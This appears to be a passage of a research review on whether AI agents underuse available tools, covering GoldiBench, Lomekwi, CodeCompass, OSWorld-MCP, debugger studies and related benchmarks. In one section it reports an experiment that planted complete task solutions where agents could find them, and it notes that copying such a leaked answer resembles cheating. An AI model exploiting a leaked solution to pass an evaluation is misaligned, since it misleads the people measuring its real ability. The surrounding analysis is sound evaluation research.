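The deliverable score is a poor substitute for that measurement. It covers only naming and nesting, and judges are instructed not to demand that designs reuse components. Opus named 6.6 layers per frame, which would have raised its score even without auto-layout. Qwen, which seldom inspected the design system first, had the second-highest deliverable score of the eleven models. So the habits that Huang and colleagues group as good practice don't always occur together, and the results don't show which of them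 matters.

It is also unclear whether the GPT models can't use auto-layout well or just tend not to. The printed prompts tell the agents to reuse the supplied components but don't mention auto-layout. Adding a sentence about it would be an easy test. All eleven models ran inside Claude Code, Anthropic's agent program, which may have suited the Claude models better.

### Agents can operate editing tools but misjudge the amount

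With photo filters, unlike auto-layout, the agent has to decide how strong the effect should be, and people who ask for edits rarely help it decide. *GoldiBench* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected posts from two online communities where people ask others to edit their pictures, and 99% to 100% of the requests named no tool. A typical request describes a look, such as a warmer or cosier photo.

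Many benchmark tasks are more explicit than that. Yang and colleagues reanalysed 94 agents' published results on the GIMP image editor tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in real desktop applications. The agents succeeded on 85% of tasks that only involved operating the program, such as changing a setting, but on 39% of editing tasks that named no tool. This gap is suggestive, but it comes from fewer than 20 feasible tasks, and the two groups of tasks differ in other ways.

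Their own benchmark removes that problem by posing the same edit in three ways. It has 500 tasks in five applications: GIMP, the photo editors darktable and RawTherapee, the drawing program Inkscape and the 3D program Blender. For each task, a hidden list of one to five operations turns a starting image into a target image. The instructions may name the tools and their values, only the tools, or only the goal. In the last two cases, the agent also sees the target image. When given only the goal, it chooses from a library of 7 to 11 operations.

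The scoring uses $\Delta E$, a standard measure of visible colour difference. If $S$ is the starting image, $T$ the target and $R$ the agent's result, then

$$\text{closeness} = 1 - \frac{\Delta E(R,T)}{\Delta E(S,T)}.$$

An exact match scores 1 and an untouched image scores 0. To pass, the agent needs a closeness of at least 0.75 and a remaining difference of at most 4. Yang and colleagues avoided AI judges because the judging method from PSBench, the Photoshop benchmark, passed 55% of edits at half strength and 58% at triple strength, compared with 84% of correct edits. A benchmark with such a judge would hardly distinguish an agent that chooses a filter's strength well from one that guesses, so it could easily miss a link between tool use and quality.

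The agents worked either by writing a list of settings or by operating the application on screen. These are the pass rates for the two closed models and the largest open one:

| Model | Method | Tools and values | Tools only | Goal only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Settings | 100% | 19.0% | 13.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | On screen | 89.5% | 32.7% | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Settings | 100% | 13.4% | 6.8% |
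| Claude Opus 5.5 | On screen | 98.8% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Settings | 100% | 10.5% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | On screen | 14.2% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

The operations include opacity in Inkscape and colour temperature in GIMP, which are similar to the functions that the GraphicBench models neglected. When the instructions gave the values, every model with at least 4 billion parameters entered them correctly in 99% to 100% of tasks. So current models can call functions like these, at least when they write the settings directly. Most of the open models still had serious trouble with the on-screen controls.

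Performance collapses when the agent has to choose the values. The agent already has the right tools by then, so the cause can't be a failure to think of them. Not knowing what the tools do doesn't seem to be the main cause either. On a subset of the tasks, adding the application's full manual changed GPT-6.1 Sol's pass rate from 17.3% to 16.7% and Opus's from 12.7% to 14.0%. Short reference cards raised GPT-6.1 Sol's pass rate to 24.0%. But when Yang and colleagues gave the models numerical measurements of how the target differed from the starting image, pass rates rose to 47.3% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 34.0% for Opus. The models could often turn a measured difference into suitable settings, but they couldn't judge the difference well by looking.

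*Designer-RSI* similarly found that its design agent, which has more than 230 tools, did no better with written workflows based on product help pages than with no workflows. Workflows that the system had revised by comparing its own successful and failed runs did help. With these, Claude Opus 4.6 won 63.5% of blind comparisons, judged by another model, against the same agent without workflows on requests from GraphicBench. Knowing how to combine tools for a job seems more useful than having a description of each one.

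Tool choice still matters in GoldiBench, though the low pass rates partly hide how much. When the agents wrote settings, withholding the tool names eliminated about 30% of GPT-6.1 Sol's remaining successes, half of Opus's and almost four-fifths of Qwen's. An agent that picks the right tool but misjudges the amount fails just like one that picks the wrong tool, so pass rates on goal-only tasks can't distinguish the two errors.

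### Agents rarely check the result

In these studies, agents most clearly underused an ordinary operation. Those that wrote settings could render their result, look at it and revise it, up to four times. On the tasks that gave only the tools, Opus stopped after one render 99.8% of the time, and GPT-6.1 Sol always did. Their results were typically still too far from the target to pass.

Yang and colleagues then required the agents to complete all four rounds. Opus's pass rate rose from 13.4% to 29.8%, and GPT-6.1 Sol's from 19.0% to 50.4%. The extra renders were available, the agents knew about them, and using them more than doubled successes. This meets all four conditions for underuse, unless the added successes aren't worth running three more rounds.

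Some of the gain may come from more reasoning rather than from viewing the result again, since setting Opus to its maximum reasoning effort raised its pass rate by about as much. The open models gained much less from the additional rounds, going from 5.6% to 8.2% on average. Stopping early hurt them less because they could view the result again and still be unable to correct it.

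## Experiments on whether agents try a tool without being told it helps

The agents in GoldiBench knew what another render would show them but didn't request one. An agent with an unfamiliar tool has less information, because it may have to call the tool to learn what it does. *Lomekwi* (Klein-Seetharaman et al., July 2026) tested whether agents make that first call without being told it will help. It used a puzzle game in which agents can build a tool and an arithmetic test in which they can look for one. In both experiments, the larger models often tried less than smaller ones, even when they succeeded more.

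### How a success rate can hide non-use

Suppose an agent can either build a tool or finish the task without it. Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues define these probabilities:

- curiosity, $C = \Pr(\text{hold})$, the chance that the agent at some point holds the parts the tool needs;
- recognition, $R = \Pr(\text{build} \mid \text{hold})$, the chance that it builds the tool if it holds the parts;
- efficiency, $E = \Pr(\text{win} \mid \text{build})$, the chance that it completes the task if it builds the tool;
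- $G = \Pr(\text{win} \cap \neg\text{build})$, the chance that it completes the task without building the tool.

Every win happens either with the tool or without it, so the overall success rate $S$ is

$$S = \Pr(\text{win} \cap \text{build}) + \Pr(\text{win} \cap \neg\text{build}).$$

The last term is $G$. An agent can't build the tool without the parts, so it builds with probability $CR$, and it builds and wins with probability $CRE$. Therefore

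$$S = CRE + G.$$

This is true by definition. But $G$ depends on $R$, because an agent that builds more often has fewer episodes where it can win without building. If $g$ is its chance of winning when it doesn't build, then $G = (1 - CR)g$.

An invented agent has $C = 0.9$, $E = 0.8$ and $g = 0.7$. If $R = 0.2$, it builds the tool in 18% of episodes and succeeds with probability $0.144 + 0.574 = 0.718$. If $R = 0.9$, it builds the tool in 81% of episodes and succeeds with probability $0.648 + 0.133 = 0.781$. Raising $R$ from 0.2 to 0.9 therefore makes the agent build the tool four and a half times as often, but raises its success rate by only 6.3 percentage points. An evaluator would need roughly 740 episodes in each condition to detect that rise reliably, but only a dozen or so to see that the agent builds the tool more often.

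The hidden difference in $R$ matters when agents can rarely succeed without the tool. Suppose harder tasks cut the chance of succeeding without it from 0.7 to 0.1. The agent with $R = 0.2$ would then succeed 23% of the time, and the one with $R = 0.9$ would succeed 67% of the time.

### The vault game

In the game, an agent must open 9, 10 or 11 locked doors with a limited number of actions. It can examine an object, combine two objects it holds, or use an object on a door. Each of these costs one action, while picking things up is free. Examining a door drops a random door's key, often a key the agent already has, and a shard of one of two to four types. One pair of shard types combines into a machine, and using the machine on a door produces that door's key. The instructions list the combine action but don't mention a machine.

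Every object has a single letter for a name, so that a model can't guess the recipe from what it has read about other games. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 26 of 40 games with these names. With pronounceable nonsense words it solved 24, but invented a fantasy plot that included a "rune-sphere". With random strings of letters and digits it lost track of its objects and solved none.

Collecting all $n$ keys takes $nH_n$ examinations on average, where $H_n = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1n$, and using them takes another $n$ actions. The budget allows 20% more than this:

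$$B = \lfloor 1.2\,(nH_n + n) \rfloor.$$

With ten doors, that is 47 actions. An agent that only collects keys then wins about 81% of the time, while one that sets out to build the machine should win about 99% or more.

Each model played 180 games. Success generally rose with model size, but Claude Opus 4.8 built the machine less often than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, as did Qwen3.5 27B compared with Qwen3.5 4B. Curiosity and efficiency also mostly rose with size, so the drop was in recognition. In a version where the machine takes two stages to build, Opus and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were much less likely than Haiku to complete the first stage. The models that completed it differed little on the second.

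In the Qwen3.5 family, building seems to rise with model size before it falls, so "larger models build less" is too simple a summary. Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues left Qwen3.5 2B and three Qwen2.5 models out of the main charts because they built the machine so rarely. The three Claude models also come from different generations, so it is hard to attribute their differences to size. $C$ is only a loose measure of curiosity here, because the free pick-up action collects everything on the ground, and an agent that wants only the keys ends up holding the shards as well.

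Whether not building was a mistake depends on how likely the agent thought a useful combination was. Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues chose settings in which building takes fewer actions on average than collecting keys, but their comparison assumes that the agent knows the machine exists. An agent that doesn't know must risk actions on combinations that may do nothing. With ten doors and two shard types, there is only one pair to try, and by their formula for collecting keys, wasting one action lowers the chance of winning from 81% to 79%. With four shard types there are six pairs, and wasting six actions lowers it to 66%. Trying every pair is therefore worthwhile if the agent thinks the chance of a useful combination is more than about 9% with two shard types, or about 45% with four.

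A 9% rate of trying the combine action is probably too low when the puzzle lists that action and includes objects with no other use. If only one pair is possible, an agent that never tries it is missing an easy opportunity. With four shard types, sticking to collecting keys is easier to defend, especially as the instructions tell the agent to minimise its actions.

### The long-division test

The other experiment, Recognition MCP, has no building step and tests only whether the agent decides to try a tool. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way of connecting tools to models.) The agent gets a list of 4 to 20 tools and a long-division problem in which the number to be divided has 8 to 16 digits. It can do the division itself or look for the one tool that returns the answer. The tools have names like "tool_x", take no parameters, and share the same description: "An available operation.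 Calling it may or may not help."

Every tool call returned "no result", and Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues scored each run afterwards as if each tool in turn had been the useful one. An agent that tried 3 of 12 tools before submitting its answer therefore got credit for finding the useful tool in 3 of 12 cases. This is a fair shortcut, since an agent would see only "no result" until it reached the useful tool anyway. But the recognition score is then just the share of listed tools that the agent tries. A perfect score requires an agent to continue after as many as 19 failures in a row, which is closer to persistence than to recognition.

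The table shows the results for the Qwen3.5 models. In the runs for the last column, the prompt also said that exactly one tool could solve the problem, but not which one.

| Model | Recognition | Tool calls per run | Recognition when told one tool works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.29 | 3.1 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.60 |

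Without that hint, recognition fell steadily as model size increased, while the win rate rose from 0.46 for the 2B model to 0.88 for the 27B model. Recognition fell because the larger models could more often win without the tools. The 2B model solved only 35 of 180 problems by hand and often tried the tools because it had no other way to win. The 27B model solved 157 by hand and made no tool calls in 154 runs.

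The older families were less regular. Qwen2.5 peaked at 0.72 with the 3B model and fell to about 0.15 at 14B and 32B. Qwen3 peaked at 0.93 with the 8B model and fell to 0.06 at 32B.

### What the hint shows about disposition

When told that one of the tools worked, the largest models tried far more of them. Recognition rose from 0.02 to 0.60 for Qwen3.5 27B, from 0.15 to 0.89 for Qwen2.5 32B, and from 0.06 to 0.85 for Qwen3 32B. These models could already search the list, and the hint didn't include how to call a tool or which one to choose. Their low scores without the hint therefore reflect their disposition more than their ability.

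Qwen3 32B is the best example of underuse here. It tried about 6% of the tools on the list, even though the budget allowed about 1,800 tokens for each. It also had almost nothing to lose by trying them, because it solved none of its 180 problems by hand.

For Qwen3.5 27B, the charge of underuse is much weaker. It already solved 87% of the problems, so a perfect tool could have rescued at most 23 of its 180 runs. Suppose a model solves a problem by hand with probability $h$, and believes with probability $q$ that the list contains a useful tool. Trying the whole list then raises its chance of success by at most

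$$q(1 - h).$$

If $q = 0.1$, that is 10 percentage points for Qwen3 32B but only 1.3 for Qwen3.5 27B, in return for up to 20 calls. There were also good reasons to put $q$ lower. A tool with no parameters has no obvious way to receive the numbers in the problem, so a careful reader of the tool list might well conclude that none of these tools could do division. The prompt also told the models that their token budget was strict and to be efficient, so a model already good at long division might reasonably have ignored the tools.

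The hint gave the models new reason to think the tools might help, so their response to it doesn't show that they were wrong to ignore the tools without it. A better test would tell the models that a useful tool is present in 10% or 50% of problems, for example, vary the resources each call uses, and check whether they search when the expected benefit justifies it. Searching also has a downside. With the hint, Qwen3.5 27B solved only 119 problems by hand instead of 157, perhaps because the failed calls distracted it or used up tokens.

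With the hint, recognition in Qwen3.5 falls as the models get larger, then rises again at 27B. Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues connect this to *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022), which describes the same U shape on other tasks. They think small models search because they can't do the arithmetic, medium ones overrate their arithmetic, and the largest try the tools as a hedge. The 9B model fits this account, since it made no call in 80 of 180 runs even with the hint. But the evidence for the upturn is one model per family, Qwen3 doesn't clearly show the U, and nobody manipulated the models' confidence to test whether it was the cause.

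The experiments have other limitations. Each vault setting has only 20 games per model. Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues turned off the reasoning mode of the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models in the division test, and no model in that test was larger than 32B. Current frontier agents might behave quite differently.

### Overconfidence with a familiar tool

An older experiment avoids the problem of mysterious labels by using a tool the models already knew how to use. In *Steering Large Language Models between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning*, Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI's models a code interpreter and let them decide when to write code. GPT-4o multiplied small numbers correctly in text and wrote code for very large ones, but for numbers in between it often answered in text and got the answer wrong. The weaker GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 switched to code at smaller numbers and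 got every multiplication right.

The same reversal appeared in Game 24, where the player must combine a set of numbers to make 24. GPT-4o answered in text every time, while the two weaker models usually wrote code and did better. GPT-4o underused the tool here, unlike Qwen3.5 27B in most of its long division, because it failed problems that the tool would have helped it solve.

However, when Chen and colleagues instructed the models to answer with code, the models did no better on Game 24 than when answering in text, and sometimes did worse. Much of the code just checked a guess instead of searching through the combinations. GPT-4o's neglect of the interpreter was therefore only part of the problem.

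### Agents that see a solution and pass over it

Agents have little reason to try a tool with no parameters and no real description. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested the opposite case by putting complete solutions where agents would come across them. They added a command to AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, and its documentation said that it "returns the complete solution to this task". The open model gpt-oss-120b saw this documentation in 97.5% of runs but called the command in only 0.5%. It completed only 43% of the tasks, so the command could have helped it complete more.

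In Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the solution was a script in the agent's working folder. Three models came across it in 79% to 81% of runs but opened or ran it in 37% to 50%.

Engländer and colleagues had a second model read what the agents wrote just after seeing each solution they didn't use. In AppWorld, gpt-oss-120b didn't mention the command in 78% of these cases, and in another 21% it mentioned it but made no plan to investigate. The second model found no run on any benchmark in which the agent avoided a solution because it suspected a trap. Agents said they preferred their own approach in at most 4.9% of cases. Written reasoning can leave out an agent's actual reasons, but there is little evidence in these records that agents considered the solutions and rejected them.

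They also tested whether the agents could use a solution once they paid attention to it. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used the script in 37% of runs. This rose to 53% when a message, shown when it found the script, asked it to consider whether anything it had seen was relevant, and to 95% when the instructions told it to find and run the script. As with Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues' hint, prompting led the agent to use an ability it already had.

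Copying a planted solution looks a lot like cheating, and a developer might prefer an agent that ignores a leaked answer and does the work. The low rate of use shows that agents can overlook an obviously relevant command, but they might not overlook a legitimate one as often. Trials with ordinary documented tools in coding agents are a better guide to how often agents overlook legitimate tools.

On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used the script in 11% of runs at low reasoning effort, 28% at medium and 37% at high. The larger Qwen models might therefore have tried more of the tools if reasoning had been turned on. A stronger agent also doesn't always explore less, since gpt-oss-120b both succeeded and investigated more often when it reasoned for longer. On AppWorld, though, it almost never called the solution command at any level of effort.

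### Trying a tool and learning from it

An agent that tries an unfamiliar tool may still learn nothing useful. *Lightweight Tool Probing* (Mao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents that never investigate a tool, agents that investigate but get no usable evidence, and agents that have the evidence but don't apply it. The paper defines a rate for each failure but doesn't estimate any of them. The division test measures only whether agents investigate.

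The benchmark *OpaqueToolsBench* (Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) hides tools' names and documentation. In one part, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini received a description of what each tool did but no information about its parameters. Both models repeatedly called the tools with no arguments, got no usable evidence, and scored zero. A model then rewrote the documentation over several rounds, using the results of the calls. Accuracy reached 0.86, compared with 0.95 for full documentation.

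With the least documentation, GPT-5 went through more rounds of revision than GPT-5-mini (3.44 versus 2.96), which Hallinan and colleagues interpret as more thorough exploration by the stronger model. This is weak evidence against the Qwen results, because the two models went through almost the same number of rounds when they started with more documentation. The program's built-in loop also started each round, so the agent wasn't deciding on its own to investigate.

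Agents can perform better after seeing what their tools return. Mao and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Flash try out a set of tools in a sandbox (an isolated copy of the environment) before it saw any tasks. They saved the results and showed it a few relevant ones as it worked. Its success rate on 800 multi-step tasks rose from 41.75% to 49.75%, while it used about 9% more tokens. In a later comparison, calling functions at random in the sandbox kept 83% of the improvement, so most of the benefit didn't depend on choosing the calls cleverly.

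GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.5-397B started with higher success rates and gained less, 4.5 and 1.6 points respectively. This fits the idea that a capable model can have less reason to investigate, but two models are too few to establish it. The saved results turned 121 of DeepSeek's failures into successes, but also turned 58 of its successes into failures.

An agent that makes more calls doesn't always explore better. *ToolCompass* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counted agents' calls on AppWorld tasks that needed apps they hadn't seen in training. An agent trained only on whether it completed its tasks averaged 31.6 calls, including 10.5 useful trials and 12.8 unproductive ones. An agent trained to match reference sequences of calls averaged 20.9 calls, but only 4.2 were useful trials. An agent trained with the paper's own method, which teaches a model to treat tools with similar functions alike,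 averaged 26.5 calls, including 12.6 useful trials and 4.1 unproductive ones, and had the highest success rate.

The paper concludes that discouraging trial calls harms agents on unfamiliar tools. The evidence is fairly thin, because the agent trained on reference sequences completed only about 12 fewer of the 417 unfamiliar tasks than the agent trained on outcomes. The agent trained on reference sequences also did better on familiar tasks.

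Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, measured exploration without giving agents a task. They put agents in simulated worlds for up to 100 steps, with no goal except to learn what they could, then checked how many of the important places, objects and possible actions the agents had found. Agents trained only to complete tasks often stopped early or kept returning to the same few things. Qwen3.5 27B may have skipped its tools because it already knew the answer, but that can't explain the limited exploration here, since these agents had no problem to solve.

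## Trials that add a specialised tool to coding and computer-use agents

Unlike the agents in the division test, an agent with a documented tool doesn't have to guess what the tool is for, but it may still leave the tool unused, even when its instructions say to use it. In *The Navigation Paradox in Large-Context Agentic Coding*, Paipuru (2026) gave Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, a tool called CodeCompass and told it to call the tool before editing any file. The agent never called the tool in 58% of trials.

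### A map of a program's dependencies

Changing one file of a program can break another, even if the two have hardly any words in common. This can happen when one file defines a kind of object and the other creates such objects. CodeCompass takes the name of a file and returns the files directly linked to it. One task is to add a logging option to a class called BaseRepository. The file database.py, which creates the repository objects, also needs attention. A keyword search doesn't lead to it, but a single CodeCompass call lists it.

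The 30 tasks all concern one Python web application of about 3,500 lines. They fall into three equal groups:

- keyword tasks, where searching for words from the request finds every file needed;
- structural tasks, where the files needed are two to four links away from a file the request names;
- hidden tasks, where the files needed share no vocabulary with the request, and only the links between files lead to them.

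The agent did each task three times on its own, three times with a list of ten files ranked by keyword match, and three times with CodeCompass. Paipuru ran out of credit with the model provider, so the study has only 258 of the planned 270 trials. The score is coverage, the share of the necessary files that the agent read or edited.

| Task group | Agent alone | With keyword list | With CodeCompass | Trials that called CodeCompass |
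|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword | 90.0% | 100.0% | 88.9% | 6 of 27 |
| Structural | 79.7% | 85.1% | 76.4% | 0 of 30 |
| Hidden | 76.2% | 78.2% | 99.4% | 31 of 31 |
| All | 82.0% | 87.1% | 88.3% | 37 of 88 |

### Comparing trials with and without a call

In Paipuru's headline result, coverage averaged 99.5% in trials where the agent called CodeCompass and 80.2% in trials where it didn't. But 31 of the 37 trials with a call were hidden tasks, and none of the 51 without one were, so this mostly compares hidden tasks with other tasks.

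Let $Y_1$ be the coverage a trial would reach with a call, and $Y_0$ the coverage it would reach without one. The gap between users and non-users is then

$$E[Y_1 \mid \text{used}] - E[Y_0 \mid \text{not used}] = E[Y_1 - Y_0 \mid \text{used}] + \big(E[Y_0 \mid \text{used}] - E[Y_0 \mid \text{not used}]\big).$$

The term right after the equals sign is the tool's benefit in the trials that used it. The large bracket is the selection effect, the difference that would have existed even if no agent had called the tool.

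The agent without CodeCompass provides an estimate of how the trials that used the tool would have gone without it. Weighted to the same mix of 31 hidden and 6 keyword trials, its coverage is about 78.4%. The 19.3-point gap therefore combines a benefit from the tool of about 21.1 points with a selection effect of about −1.8 points. The selection effect is small here, but the headline comparison does not guarantee that.

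On the hidden tasks, coverage was 99.4% with CodeCompass and 76.2% without it. Across all tasks, adding the tool raised coverage by only 6.3 points, because the other two groups of tasks showed no improvement.

The keyword tasks show how comparing trials that used the tool with trials that didn't can mislead. The published averages imply that the agent found every necessary file in the 6 trials where it called the tool, and about 86% of them in the 21 where it didn't. But the agent did no better overall with the tool available than without it. The 14-point gap may have arisen because the agent called the tool on tasks where it would have found every file anyway, though 6 trials are too few to be sure.

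The 23-point gain on hidden tasks is large, but it measures files opened, not correct edits. The prompt also told the agent to read every file that CodeCompass returned, so an agent that followed its instructions would get high coverage even if it then broke the program. Paipuru also designed the hidden tasks so that keyword search would fail and following the links between files would work, and such tasks may be rare in ordinary programming.

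### Why the agent skipped CodeCompass on structural tasks

The hidden trials in the table used an improved prompt. In an initial batch, the agent had called the tool in 30 of 35 hidden trials. Paipuru then put the instruction in a mandatory checklist at the end of the prompt, and the agent called the tool in all 31 trials. The paper doesn't make clear which prompt the structural trials used, so the rates for the two groups may reflect different wording as well as different tasks. But wording can't explain most of the gap, since the agent called the tool in 30 of 35 hidden trials even with the initial prompt, and in none of the structural trials.

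The initial batch probably also explains why the paper gives a non-use rate of 58% in one place and 61% in another. If we count those 35 trials instead of the later 31, the agent ignored the tool in 56 of 92, or 61%.

Paipuru suggests that the agent calls the tool when it senses that a task is difficult. This fits poorly with the paper's claim that the agent can't tell in advance that a task has a hidden dependency, since it would then have no reason to treat the hidden tasks differently. The tool may simply have been of little use for structural tasks. The paper's example of one asks the agent to move a component into a file that apparently doesn't exist yet, so a dependency map would have no information about that file. The tool may also have failed to load properly in the trials where the agent ignored a direct instruction 30 times out of 30. That is odd behaviour for an agent, and the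 paper describes no check that the tool had loaded.

It isn't clear that the agent underused the tool on the structural tasks. Without CodeCompass, the agent left about a fifth of the necessary files unopened, so there was room for improvement. But those files were several links away and CodeCompass returns only direct neighbours, so one call might not have been enough. Requiring the agent to call the tool, as Wu and colleagues did with searches, would have shown whether the tool helps on these tasks.

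### OSWorld-MCP's tool invocation rate

A computer-use agent operates ordinary desktop programs by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing. A tool usually gives it a shortcut. For example, installing an extension in the code editor VS Code takes at least four on-screen actions or one tool call. *OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) added 158 tools to the OSWorld benchmark and let agents choose between a tool and an on-screen action at every step. Human reviewers marked 250 of the 361 tasks as "tool-beneficial", meaning a tool would make the work substantially more efficient.

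Jia and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest tool invocation rate of the single models they tested, at only 36.3%. It's natural to read this as the share of tasks on which the model called a tool, and Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Screenshots or Tools?*, read it that way. But the definition is

$$\text{TIR} = \frac{n_t + n_g}{N_t + N_g},$$

where $N_t$ is the number of tool-beneficial tasks and $n_t$ the number of these that the agent solved with at least one tool call, while $N_g$ is the number of other tasks and $n_g$ the number of these that it solved without one. A failed task lowers the rate whatever the agent did, so the rate can't exceed the success rate, which was 43.3% for Claude Sonnet 4. An agent that called a suitable tool on every tool-beneficial task and failed them all would get no credit for any of those calls. Jia and colleagues also find that models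 with higher rates tend to succeed more often, but the definition makes this likely from the start.

The same data give a more useful figure, the share of solved tasks in which the model called a tool. On tool-beneficial tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 had a tool invocation rate of 35.3% and a success rate of 42.4%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 83%, so the model seldom neglected its tools, at least when it succeeded.

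The table below shows the same calculation for later results from *ToolCUA* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which used the benchmark's 333 feasible tasks. The newest models in the table are Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5, and newer versions have since replaced all three. EvoCUA and ToolCUA are models trained specifically for computer use.

| Model | Success, screen only | Success, tools added | Share of solved tool-beneficial tasks with a call |
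|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.9% | 48.4% | 84% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | not given | 41.1% | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47.7% | 43.5% | 80% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 41.1% | 38.1% | 76% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 52.6% | 40.5% | 34% |
| ToolCUA-8B | 42.9% | 46.8% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | not given | 40.8% | 2% |

Models of similar overall ability used the tools very differently. Qwen3.5 solved about 99 of the 238 tool-beneficial tasks but called a tool in only about 2 of those solutions. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded about as often and called tools in most of its solutions.

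More tool use didn't mean better results, either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called tools often but scored 13.5 points lower with them than without, although it took an average of 19.1 steps instead of 23.3. The label "tool-beneficial" means that tools offer a shorter route, not that they make success more likely. A model that clicks more reliably than it calls tools may be right to keep clicking, unless saving steps matters more than avoiding failures.

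It is less certain that the tools themselves caused the harm. Jia and colleagues found that tools raised Claude Sonnet 4's success rate from 40.1% to 43.3%, whereas Hu and colleagues report a fall from 47.7% to 43.5%. The two results with tools are almost identical, so the disagreement is about how well the model does using the screen alone. Jia and colleagues ran every single model in the same scaffold and warn that this may have changed some scores. If the higher screen-only figures come from a scaffold better suited to clicking, part of the apparent harm comes from the change of scaffold. The conference version of *OSWorld-MCP* reports a different rise, from 38.9% to 45.0%. Effects of a few percentage points on this benchmark are therefore not very informative.

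### Success rates that change without a tool call

Fan and colleagues counted calls on failed tasks as well as solved ones, which gives a proper invocation rate. They tested two versions of the small open model Qwen3-VL-8B on 309 of the tasks, 230 of which had a suitable tool. The version that writes out its reasoning called a tool on 55 tasks, or 23.9% of the 230. The other version, which doesn't reason first, called one on 32, or 13.9%. In the media player VLC, 16 of 17 tasks had a suitable tool, but neither version called one.

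Adding the tools raised the reasoning version's success from 30.5% to 34.5% and lowered the other version's from 25.4% to 19.5%. Some of these changes can't be due to tool calls. The reasoning version's success in VLC rose from 24.7% to 40.0%, although it called no tools there. In the image editor GIMP, which has no tools in this benchmark, the other version's success fell from 57.7% to 34.6%. Fan and colleagues attribute such changes to the altered prompt and to variation between runs, so comparing an agent's scores with and without a set of tools doesn't isolate the effect of using them.

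Comparing tasks with and without a tool call is a worse way to measure the effect of tools, as results for the word processor Writer show. The reasoning version succeeded on 42% of the Writer tasks where it called a tool and 82% of those where it didn't. This 40-point gap overstates the effect of calling a tool, since making the tools available lowered success across all Writer tasks by only about 6 points, from 51.3% to 45.2%. Fan and colleagues think the model called tools on harder tasks and also filled in some tool parameters badly. The size of the gap is also doubtful. The model called a tool on about half of the Writer tasks, so rates of 42% and 82% should average about 61%, not 45%. The success rates by tool use and the overall rate may come from different runs.

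This selection effect is the opposite of the one among CodeCompass's keyword tasks, where agents may have called the tool on easier tasks. Evaluators can't assume that the tasks where agents used a tool were easier or harder than the rest.

Low tool use by these small models isn't all underuse, because a model whose tool calls don't have the intended effect loses little by clicking instead. When Fan and colleagues got the reasoning version to call more tools, its success on new tasks didn't improve. Its calls nearly always ran without an error, but none of 23 find-and-replace calls or 16 file conversions had the intended effect. The tools reported success even when a search had matched nothing.

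Stronger agents can also write shell commands. In *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), 34% of the public tasks list graphical software as the main tool, but agents mostly worked around it with commands and scripts. In *RecreationWorld* (2026), however, GPT-6 Astra had the highest score of four models and made the most use of the screen, with 49.5% of its calls for looking at it and 23.4% for clicking or typing. These shares probably overstate how much of the work happened on screen, because each click counts as a separate call, while a shell call counts once even if it performs ten operations.

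### Debuggers

A debugger pauses a running program at a chosen line so that a programmer can inspect its state and continue step by step. Early agents had mixed results with pdb, Python's standard debugger. *debug-gym* (2025) found that o1-preview, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired significantly more bugs with it. In the same study, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini repaired fewer with it, as Daxerer, Glock and colleagues (2026) recount in *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?* *Pdb or Not to Be* (2026) also cites a study, SWE-PDB, in which models seldom used debugger commands before further training.

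Daxerer and colleagues tested much newer models, measuring both how much they used a debugger and how much it helped. They put 610 single-line faults into short programs that solve coding puzzles, then rewrote each faulty program in up to five ways that left its behaviour unchanged. The agent had to name the faulty line. In one condition it had only the source code and a description of what the program should do. In another it could also use a debugger or run its own test scripts. In the last it had the same tools and two extra sentences telling it to use them actively before deciding. The table gives the results for the 3,022 rewritten programs.

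| Model | Correct: no tools / optional / encouraged | Runs using debugger: optional / encouraged | Tokens per run, thousands: optional / encouraged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.9% / 99.9% / 99.9% | 0.2% / 100% | 4.9 / 32.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 96.7% / 98.2% / 98.8% | 0.3% / 100% | 3.3 / 55.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97.9% / 99.1% / 99.2% | 6.2% / 41.7% | 38.3 / 73.5 |

The agents almost never opened the debugger when it was optional. But two sentences of instruction were enough to make both GPT models use it every time, so the low rate reflects a tendency rather than an inability. The agents were mostly right not to use it. Sol found 99.9% of the faults by reading the code, so it had almost nothing to gain from the debugger. Qwen got nearly all of the available benefit by running short test scripts, which it did in almost every run.

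Luna is the only possible case of underuse. When the tools were optional, it answered without using any in 88% of runs. Encouragement helped it find about 6 more faults per 1,000 runs and raised the cost of those runs from $0.38 to $1.60. Each extra fault therefore cost about 20 cents, which is cheap if a programmer would otherwise have to look for it. The 1,000 runs also took about 11 hours longer in total, or nearly two hours per extra fault, though a developer could run many of them at once. The debugger may not explain the improvement, because the encouraged runs also included far more test scripts.

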